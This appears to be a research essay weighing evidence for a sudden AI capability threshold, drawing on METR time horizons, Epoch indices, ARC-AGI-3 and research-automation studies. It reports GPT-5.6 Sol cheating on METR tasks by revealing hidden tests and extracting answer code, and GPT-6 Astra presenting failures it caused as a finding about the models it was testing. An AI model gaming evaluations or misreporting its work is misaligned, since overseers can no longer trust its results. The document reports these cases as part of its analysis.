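Ngo and Shah discuss a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expects the monkeys' progress to be much smoother than our ancestors' was. Ngo leans slightly towards expecting a jump similar to the one our ancestors made.

Ngo also doubts that developers will always reward the right thing. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in their book *Perceptrons*. Developers might train AI on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the skills carry over, as happened with GPT-3. A valuable ability could then go unrewarded, as culture did in chimpanzees. Shah replies that progress can be continuous without clever developers, as long as they keep judging systems by their usefulness.

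Developers now train models directly on long tasks, so training rewards planning much more directly than it did for GPT-3. This makes Christiano's argument that AI development differs from evolution stronger than it was in 2020.

### What culture added

Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that the jump in human abilities came from culture. In his account, individual brains improved smoothly, but nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Humans then began to pass on much more of what they had learned, so each generation could build on the knowledge of the last.

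He supports this with arithmetic. If a brain makes two learning updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection updates the genes once. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survives in culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as the genes. This assumes that one update in a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of selection, which is hard to check. But even if the assumption is wrong by a factor of 1,000, culture would still advance about 100 times as fast.

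Pope sees no similar reserve of wasted learning in AI. Developers already put most of their computing power into large training runs, and models learn from text that people have accumulated over centuries. If culture caused the human jump, AI has had the benefit of it from the start.

Comparisons of children with apes fit his account fairly well. In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged about two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on physical tasks, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, but much better on social ones, such as copying a solution. This suggests that a talent for learning from others appears before any general superiority in reasoning. However, the apes had to learn from human experimenters, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Results from toddlers also don't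 show what an adult brain could do without culture.

The timing is also evidence that a general brain wasn't enough by itself to make humans highly capable in practice. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) gives a rough timeline in which *Homo sapiens* has existed for hundreds of thousands of years, cultural transmission for tens of thousands, agriculture for millennia and industry for centuries. People with much the same brains as ours therefore lived for a very long time without farming or industry. The length of the lag is uncertain, because songs and wooden tools rarely survive and brains may have gone on changing in small ways.

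Culture doesn't remove the possibility of a threshold, though. Young chimpanzees also learn by watching their elders, so something has to explain why only human culture took off. Ngo cites work by the biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on how accurately animals copy one another. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *f*, a chain of people who each teach one other person has an average length of

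1 / (1 − *f*)

counting the first teacher. That is 10 people when *f* is 90% and 20 when it is 95%. A commenter objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so better copying might add skills to a culture gradually, without a jump in their number. Ngo agreed that the argument wasn't conclusive.

A true critical point appears if people can teach more than one learner. Suppose everyone who knows a skill teaches it to 1.1 people on average. If 90% of learners copy it accurately, each expert leaves 0.99 successors, and 100 experts dwindle to about 61 after 50 generations. If 95% do, each expert leaves 1.045 successors, and 100 experts become about 900. A slight improvement in copying can decide whether a skill dies out or spreads. Yudkowsky's chain-reaction comparison depends on this kind of self-sustaining process, but here it occurs in a population, and each brain's planning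 ability could improve smoothly throughout.

### Replies to Pope

Pope concluded that the human jump is no evidence at all about AI if we understand its cause and that cause doesn't apply to AI. Mowshowitz thinks this goes too far. He argues that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, people would reasonably have taken that as a sign that AI would develop gradually too, so its sudden rise must be at least slight evidence that AI will develop suddenly.

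He is right about the direction, but how much we should update depends on how well Pope's cultural explanation works. Suppose a jump like ours was 90% likely if minds have a general core that is easy to build, and 60% likely if they don't, because culture could have caused it anyway. Seeing the jump should then multiply the odds of such a core by only 1.5. The better culture explains the jump, the closer that multiplier gets to one.

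Mowshowitz also points out that AI systems could do for one another what culture did for people, by improving AI research and producing training data for their successors. Pope accepts that both might cause a fast takeoff, but expects them to be less abrupt than human culture was. Either would be a feedback loop across many systems rather than an agency threshold.

In his 2025 review of the debate, Byrnes objects that passing on ideas is only one of three ingredients of the open-ended learning he describes, and that the models available when he wrote largely lacked the other two, judging ideas and building on them. He also denies that the human jump was a single event that ended once people began to share knowledge. He expects the same cycle of inventing, judging and accumulating to bring even stranger changes in the next 100,000 years than in the last 100,000.

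Byrnes's objection weakens Pope's claim that AI has already had its equivalent of the human jump. But it doesn't show that the missing abilities will arrive suddenly, since judgement and the accumulation of knowledge can both improve gradually. A model might first learn to keep reliable notes on one project, then to correct them, and only later to build a new field of knowledge on them.

### From evolution to gradient descent

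Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to support detailed predictions. He prefers to compare the genome with the code developers write to train a model, and a person's lifetime of learning with the training itself. In this comparison, the small genetic change that made humans general corresponds to a new training method. The human case then suggests that a modest change in method could add a great deal of capability, but not that a model's skills would suddenly merge partway through a training run. Children, the closest human equivalent of a model in training, take years to become good planners.

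Even if general ability is only a small change away from present designs, it might not appear as a sudden jump between models. Many developers would have a chance of finding the change, and the first version may well be weak, as Christiano expects.

On the other hand, a powerful new method could have a larger effect if developers found it late. Ngo suggests that insights and computing power may multiply each other's effects, so an idea that would have brought a modest gain on small computers could bring a large one on today's. AI also wouldn't have to repeat the long human lag, because early humans had to build up their knowledge from almost nothing, while a model that became a general planner would already have most of what people have written down.

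Human evolution is good evidence that small changes to an existing design can produce general ability, but only weak evidence about how quickly that ability would appear under gradient descent. The change took our ancestors hundreds of thousands of generations, and we can't tell from their history how many training steps or model releases that corresponds to.

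## What the growth in task length says about a threshold

METR has estimated time horizons for AI models going back to GPT-2 in 2019, which makes it possible to look for a jump between one release and the next. These estimates are most relevant to the error-recovery version of the threshold claim, because an agent that began to repair its mistakes faster than they spread would suddenly finish much longer tasks.

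### How METR estimates a horizon

METR asks the professionals it times to work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. For the 29% of tasks without enough valid times, METR uses an expert's estimate.

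Each agent then attempts every task about six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits its curve to the logarithm of task length, which treats the step from one hour to two as equal to the step from ten hours to twenty. The 50% horizon *H* and the slope β together give the horizon at any other level of reliability. For 80% it is

*H*₈₀ = *H* × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a sixteenth of it if β is 0.5, because the curve is shallower.

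### From four minutes to sixteen hours

METR revised its estimates twice in early 2026. In January it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 (METR, 2026). In March it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which had penalised steep slopes. The mistake made the curves slightly too shallow and inflated the strongest models' horizons. According to METR's note on its modelling (METR, 2026), the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

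The table keeps the two sets of values apart. Most of the corrected ones are the rounded figures that Lee gives.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon, January 2026 | 50% horizon after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 3 hours |
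| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | | At least 16 hours |

METR also quotes a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, measured on the original suite. So one unchanged model has had three different horizons, which is a good reason not to read much into a small difference between two models.

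On the corrected values, the horizon doubled about seven and a half times in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. It doubled roughly every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and roughly every three months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. METR's January fits, which use more models, also show the doubling time shortening. It is 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

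Some of this speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. The old suite gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, while the new one gave 131. The new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which made the trend steeper.

Errors in the human times seem to matter less for the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about how long tasks take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting the failed attempts alone, however, raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

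### What each view predicted

Anyone who expects continuous progress would have predicted a curve much like this one. But the curve is also consistent with a threshold further ahead, so how strongly it counts against a threshold depends on where someone expected the threshold to be.

Suppose that someone in 2023 thought there was a 50% chance of a threshold somewhere between four-minute tasks and tasks that take a working year (2,000 hours). That range covers about 15 doublings, and they thought a jump was equally likely at each one. Agents have now gone through half of the range without an obvious jump, so this person should lower their estimate of the chance that the range contains a threshold from 50% to about 33%. Someone who had expected the jump at about an hour should have changed their mind almost completely, but someone who expected it at a month has learned nothing yet. Yudkowsky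 and Soares never tied their threshold to a task length, so the growth in task length is hardly evidence against their view.

The largest recent step was to Claude Opus 4.6. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026) forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 15 hours as her 20th percentile and 24 as her median. The leading model at the time, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Three weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative. An increase from five hours to 12 in two and a half months is well above the trend. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, so the data are also consistent with little improvement over Opus 4.5.

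### Why the doubling time has shrunk

If agents were approaching a recovery threshold, their horizons should grow faster and faster. In the earlier model of errors that breed, where *c* is the rate at which an agent fixes its errors and *b* the rate at which each error produces new ones, the horizon is proportional to

1 / (1 − *c*/*b*)

so it doubles every time the gap between *c* and *b* halves. If agents closed the gap at a steady pace, each doubling would take half as long as the one before. Fitted to seven and a half doublings in 35 months, the first would take about a year and a half and the seventh about eight days. The actual doublings shortened from about six months to about three, which rules out this simplest version.

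A gentler acceleration remains possible. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has forecast that horizons will grow faster than exponentially. As an illustration, if one doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total for all future doublings is

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / 0.1 = 40 months

The horizon would then have no limit after 40 months, although no single model would have made a large jump. The main reason to expect such a curve is that each increase in project length may require fewer new skills than the last. Someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, whereas someone who can follow a one-minute instruction may be unable to do an hour of programming.

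In its 2025 paper, METR reported that an exponential fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite on a definite date. That comparison leaves out most of the fast growth since then, so it is weak evidence about the present.

A change in training method would also explain the shorter doubling times. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, in late 2024, and developers have since put far more effort into reinforcement learning. This would shorten the horizon's doubling time once, after which it should hold steady. If AI were approaching a threshold, the doubling time should keep getting shorter.

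METR's estimates are too noisy to show whether the doubling time for task length is still getting shorter. If it fell by 10%, from four months to 3.6, nobody could detect the change, because the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 alone runs from about five hours to 66.

The bend looks larger in Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis than on METR's chart. They estimated how hard each task is for AI separately from how long it takes people, and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase. Leading models took 2023 and most of 2024 to make the easier increase, then made the harder one in about a year. If the estimate is right, the models' underlying ability has accelerated more than the doubling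 times suggest.

That doesn't decide between the two explanations, because a new training method could also produce a large acceleration. AI's contribution to research could be another cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes, with a lot of uncertainty, roughly 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the company's use of AI, and is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the cause. METR also warned that the pace between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

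The change in training method seems the better explanation for now. We know it happened and the timing fits, whereas nobody has measured *c* or *b* for any agent. But the explanations overlap. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes much of the growth to agents adapting to their mistakes, and they may have learned to do this through reinforcement learning on long tasks. If so, more training of the same kind could push agents over a recovery threshold.

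### What the 80% horizon adds

The chart most people share shows only the 50% horizon. Comparing the 50% and 80% horizons shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, which gives evidence about errors.

In Ord's original model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, so its 80% horizon is 0.32 of its 50% horizon. On METR's first suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half. Its actual 80% horizon was 27 minutes, or 0.09 of its 50% horizon. An agent that fit the model and had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes would finish only 9% of tasks that take people four hours and 49 minutes, while Opus 4.5 finished half of them.

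One explanation is that the agent becomes less likely to fail at any given moment as it works. On the Weibull curve that Ord later adopted, a ratio of 0.09 corresponds to a *k* of about 0.48. The hazard four hours into a task would then be about a third of the hazard after half an hour. This might happen if most of the agent's fatal mistakes, such as misreading the instructions, came early.

The other explanation is that tasks of the same length differ widely in difficulty. Suppose 60% of tasks are easy for the agent, with a constant hazard of 0.04 per hour, and 40% are hard, with a constant hazard of 1.4 per hour. The agent would then complete 80% of tasks lasting 27 minutes and almost exactly half of those lasting four hours and 49 minutes. Those figures match Opus 4.5's, even though the agent's hazard never falls during a task.

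There is good evidence that tasks of similar length differ in difficulty. If GPT-5 had an even chance on every two-hour task, it would succeed in all six runs on only about one task in 64. Instead, it succeeded every time on about a third of such tasks and failed every time on another third. The low ratio is therefore no reason to assume a falling hazard, though the hazard may be falling as well.

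To separate the two, researchers would need many runs of the same task, with a record of when each failed run became unrecoverable. If failures cluster near the start, and runs that get past it rarely fail afterwards, the hazard really falls. METR's public data mostly record only whether a run passed, so Zhao instead compared repeated short tasks with longer ones, and found no model whose hazard clearly fell.

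Part of the low ratio is also an artefact of the fitting. METR's logistic curve assumes that a strong agent will almost never fail a very short task, so a few silly failures make the whole curve shallower. In its modelling note, METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, and the 80% horizon rose from about an hour and ten minutes to more than two hours, which raised the ratio from 0.10 to over 0.2. Errors in the human times have a similar effect. After METR adjusted for them, using several different curves on the full suite, the ratio was between 0.17 and 0.20, which is still below 0.32 but much closer to it.

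OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a second check, using real work. It estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. With a constant hazard, doubling the length should have squared the success rate, giving 21%. In March the figures were 23% and 13%, where a constant hazard would have given 5%. Differences in difficulty between tasks probably explain much of the gap here too, since the October success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and only 25% for writing code that runs finished models.

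These curves could also help detect a recovery threshold. An agent that had passed one would complete nearly the same share of long tasks as of short ones, so its success curve would flatten. METR found that giving every model the same slope predicted results on unseen tasks better than fitting each model's slope separately, and Nguyen and Fithian found the same in most of their comparisons. So there was no clear flattening up to the models of early 2026, although the individual slopes may have been too noisy to show it.

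OpenAI's figures don't settle the question either. On a Weibull curve, *k* barely changed, from about 0.47 in March to 0.44 in October. On METR's logistic curve, the same four percentages imply that the slope fell from about 1 to 0.66, which would be a noticeable flattening. We would need success rates at more than two task lengths to choose between the curves, preferably including tasks that take people several days.

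### Where the suite runs out

Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR timed people on only five and estimated how long the rest take. METR (2026) described the suite as "now nearly saturated" in a progress report for February 2026, and since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

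A few tasks can change a leading model's score a lot. Without METR's public tasks, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from just under 12 hours to just over seven. Nearly all of its improvement over Opus 4.5 on those public tasks came from a handful of machine-learning problems that involve making a program perform as well as possible.

Cheating is an even bigger problem. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in the same harness. In one task, code it hid in its intermediate submissions revealed the tests it had to pass, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats such runs (METR, 2026).

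| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | |

If task length had doubled every four months after Opus 4.6, it would have reached about 27 hours by then. Progress had stalled according to the first scoring, but the last put GPT-5.6 Sol at ten times the trend, as we would expect at a threshold. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals, so the apparent jump probably reflects skill at finding answers.

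Gary Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that even for Mythos, whose 50% horizon is too long for the suite to measure, the suite can still measure improvement at 80% or 95%. A jump in reliability could therefore show up at those levels. But if an agent can't do a quarter of the tasks, whatever their length, its 80% horizon will stay short even after its ability to recover from errors has jumped on the rest.

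METR's tasks also differ from real work in that very few of them punish mistakes, a difference that Nathan Witkin lists in *Against the METR graph* and METR itself acknowledges. Irreversible errors would still limit an agent that had learned to fix all others, so a recovery threshold could appear earlier on METR's tasks than in real work. An agent might have an almost unlimited horizon on these tasks and still ruin a month-long project by deleting a customer's records.

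Horizons are shorter in real work than on the benchmark. OpenAI's October figures imply a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours for its own research tasks. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's data that the 80% horizon on these tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Naam is right that the benchmark overstates what agents can do in a laboratory. But growth at lower levels of reliability has been fast. OpenAI's agents completed four-to-eight-hour tasks more often in October than two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the task length they could manage at the March success rate more than doubled in seven months.

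METR has since tried to extend the range of its measurements. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title includes the phrase "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities continued to grow exponentially. One open-ended task was to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

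## Whether agents' abilities rise together across tasks

If a general planner formed inside a model, the model should improve simultaneously on tasks as different as repairing a server, filling in a tax form and designing an experiment. Developers who add skills one at a time should instead get uneven gains from each release. A general planner should have helped METR's agents design useful tests as well as finish longer tasks.

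### What each pattern would look like

Suppose a model completes 20% each of coding, legal and robot-control tasks, and its developers then train it only on more code. If the next version completes 60% of all three, the training has probably improved an ability that all three kinds of task use. If it completes 60% of the coding tasks but 22% of the others, the training has mainly improved its coding.

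Real releases are harder to interpret because developers change many things at once. A company that doubles its computing power may also add training data for every field it sells to. Coding, law and robotics could then improve together even if the model used separate skills for each. So a steady rise in many abilities is weak evidence of a planner. A sudden rise across unrelated tasks, including some that nobody trained the model to do, would be much harder to explain by extra computing power.

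Uneven scores across tasks can also mislead, because a system with an excellent planner but poor vision would do badly at any task that required reading a screen. A new planner should help with every task for which the model already had the other necessary skills, so the gains from one release to the next are better evidence of whether abilities rise together than the scores themselves.

The size of a gain also depends on where the score starts. If every improvement triples the odds of success, a model that starts at 1% rises to 3%, then 8%, 21%, 45% and 71%. The last two steps look dramatic on a chart, although they triple the odds just as the earlier steps do.

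### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. It rose 16 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 15 a year. Between o1 and Astra, no new record beat the previous one by more than about three points, which is less than three months of progress at 14 points a year.

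The index shows a break in its trend in 2024. The best score rose from 130 in June to 143 in December, when OpenAI released o1. Models that don't reason at length have improved by only 6 points a year, so they would have taken about two years to gain those 13 points. The likely cause is the change in training method that also seems to have shortened the doubling time of METR's time horizon.

A single overall score can't show whether abilities rise together, because a large gain in one field can raise it as much as small gains in many. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives separate scores for two fields. Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 despite a lower overall score. Six points is about five months of progress, so Astra's abilities in these two fields are only mildly uneven.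 But both fields are unusually easy to train for, because programs can check many of the answers.

A later, higher score is poor evidence of a break. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, puts the best score at 174, eight points above Astra's, a gain that would normally take about seven months. But Globaia gives GPT-4 122 points, while Epoch's September table gives it 126, so the figures don't seem to be on the same scale. Epoch also moved the index to a new statistical method in 2026, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

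### Unfamiliar games

The best candidate for a jump in ability is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that the ARC Prize foundation released in March 2026. Players start without knowing the rules or the goal, so an agent has to experiment to learn how each game works, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. People can solve every game, and the score depends partly on how many moves a player needs.

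ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the model a "noticeable step-function change". ARC Prize compares companies' models in a Standard harness, where a model must rely on the notes it chooses to carry forward. The best score was 0.5% in March. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, and in September Astra scored 62.7%.

That increase was extremely fast, but it happened over several steps. If we treat the scores as chances of success, Sol's odds were about 17 times the March leader's. Opus 5's odds were about five times Sol's, and Astra's were about four times Opus 5's. The steps cover unequal periods, and the test is too new to have an earlier trend for comparison.

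Progress within a single game looks more sudden. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people, even in games it could solve. Given better memory, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels. So a model may come to understand each game all at once, while the number of games models understand grows more gradually.

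### How much of the gain belongs to the harness

Astra's score also rose to 99.9% when ARC Prize used its Provider Adapter harness, which improves the model's memory by preserving its hidden reasoning between moves and condensing long conversations. The model was the same in both harnesses, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

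Memory seems to have mattered more than long reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness at the maximum setting. Its scores in the Standard harness also didn't rise steadily with more reasoning. They fell from 35.2% with no reasoning to 17.5% at the low setting, but reached 62.7% at the maximum.

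Earlier models gained from better memory as well. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing its history tripled its score. Sol then solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims a score of 99.95% for Opus 5, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. This is the vendor's own figure, and a fair comparison would need the same games and a harness not tuned to them. If the figure holds up, a model released in July could already do almost everything the test measures.

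These results fit the conjunction explanation better than the missing-core one. An agent can be good at exploring and planning and still do badly because it forgets what it has tried. Part of Astra's advantage in the Standard harness may come from better notes, which ARC Prize found unusually precise, with an algebra-like shorthand for object positions and remaining moves. But tripling Sol's leaderboard score would bring it to only about 23%, so Astra probably also plays much better than Sol when both have good memory.

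ARC Prize also tried a harness in which Astra could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards and patrols, it first wrote a program to solve mazes, then others for combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against the game. These programs could reflect separate skills, or one planner making whatever tools it needs. The games are deterministic and have definite goals, so success in them doesn't show that Astra could handle an open-ended project.

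### Other tests of the same models

If a general planner had formed between Sol and Astra, Astra should also have done much better than Sol on other agent tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, compared the two on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, and DeepSWE, which tests software engineering. OpenAI reported both models' scores on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer.

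| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% | 20 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37% | 56% | 2.2 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| DeepSWE | 72% | 68% | 0.8 |

Astra also cut the time per task on OSWorld 2.0 from about 75 minutes to 40, so it improved more there than the score alone shows. But the gains are very uneven, and the newer model did slightly worse on DeepSWE.

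Someone who believes in a threshold could reasonably reply that Sol already had good heuristics for office software and code, so a new planner would mostly help with unfamiliar tasks. Other unfamiliar tasks can test that reply. One candidate is RoboDojo, in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Astra scored only 29.8% on it, about the same as Fable 5.1's 27.6%.

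Fable 5.2, released in November, then scored 64.9%. Its odds of success were nearly five times Fable 5.1's. On FrontierSWE, a coding benchmark, the score rose from 56.3% to 69.9%, which multiplied the odds by 1.8. Hindustan Times reports that the improvement in robot control extends to tasks the model was never explicitly trained to do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also claims that the models solved two open problems about black holes and designed three working electronic devices.

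The gains announced for Fable 5.2 are the broadest from one release so far, and some of them may well come from a shared ability. But training on some robot tasks would also help with similar ones, and the announcement lists only successes. To test the threshold claim, Anthropic would have to report the change on every unrelated task it tried, including any where the model barely improved.

Different models lead on different tasks, whereas a powerful shared planner should also make one model the best at most of them. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 53.9% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, ahead of Fable 5.2's 51.4% and GPT-6.2 Astra's 41.4%. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra passes legal assignments at more than twice Fable 5.2's rate. In Kan, Megalaa and colleagues' *Evaluating Recent Model Releases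 on GDPx* (2026), which covers 206 tasks in fields from chip design to law, Astra comes first overall but is weak at software engineering. The companies presumably train for different things, and that still seems to affect results a great deal.

METR found much larger differences when it compared time horizons across domains in 2025. The best models had horizons of roughly one to three hours in software, competition mathematics and science questions. Their horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. At four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving system improved far more slowly than models did in these domains. METR warned that the data were noisy. We would expect parallel growth from such different levels if extra computing power and training were improving separate skills, but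 also if models had a single general planning ability and poor vision held them back on computer use.

One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, by the business professor Ethan Mollick, comes closer to testing an agent with an unfamiliar tool. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a games console, for which he could find no public instructions. The model read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the joystick, and wrote six games that worked the first time. Although the device was unfamiliar, the task used familiar skills, since programmers often work out how a device functions by reading its software. It was also a single demonstration. Mollick still found important gaps in many kinds of task, which is why he calls the model "jagged".

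### A network attack in 32 steps

Complete success can appear suddenly when a task has many steps. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview then became the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

The share of attempts that finished the attack rose from zero to 30%, but the previous model was already getting halfway, which a record of only finished attacks would have missed. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing at each step and stops at its first failure. To average 16 of the 32 steps, it needs to get each one right about 95.3% of the time. To finish in three attempts out of ten, it needs about 96.3%, so under these assumptions the two results differ by only one percentage point of reliability per step.

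The model also implies that an agent averaging 16 steps would finish 22% of the time and would have only about a 9% chance of failing ten times in a row. Opus 4.6 may therefore have been stuck at a few particularly hard steps that Mythos Preview could get past. Either way, the institute's measure showed the ability developing before any AI model could complete the attack.

### How much research AI can lead

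Research is a good place to look for a general planner because it combines coding, reading, experimental design and judgement. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. The change looks sharp, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the share could also have risen because staff became more willing to delegate.

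Counting only work above a cut-off can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose each piece of work gets a score for how much Claude contributed, the scores follow a bell curve, and Claude counts as leading any piece that scores above a fixed level. If every score rises by the same amount each month, the share that Claude leads could go from 1% to 2%, 4%, 7%, 11%, 18% and 26%.

OpenAI's figures suggest that its agents were less independent. In September it reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks its agents completed successfully. If the same was true in October, when agents completed 35% of such tasks, they completed fewer than 18% of all such tasks without help. The two companies' claims are compatible, because an agent can lead a project and still occasionally need human help.

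In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) examined the quality of agents' finished research. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. Two projects are a very small sample, and both models are now several months old, but newer models show much the same gap between technical skill and judgement.

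Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's system card on a biology exercise in which expert teams worked with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic noted "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of a small variation. Mowshowitz describes the latest results as a modest improvement, but expects a step change at some point, when someone overcomes these failures.

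Epoch's staff found similar weaknesses when they tried to hand over their work to AI systems. Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) graded the systems by the standards they apply to employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, and did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

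Newer models didn't close the gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested in November, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met Epoch's standard. But Epoch had already dropped one task from the test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch has partly automated that job, while people still do the rest.

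## Whether agents' behaviour becomes more coherent

An AI system could have every skill that a job at Epoch requires and still do the job badly, because it pursues different ends at different times or leaves some of its skills unused. A general planner should prevent much of this. Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its electricity bill. If one planning process directs the agent, the agent will work on the bill in every run, however the manager phrases the request, and will still be working on it a week later. If it can compare tariffs when asked, it will also compare them without being told to.

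Researchers have looked for all of these signs, though rarely in the same models. The best-known study concerns the first sign, whether a model behaves the same way from one run to the next.

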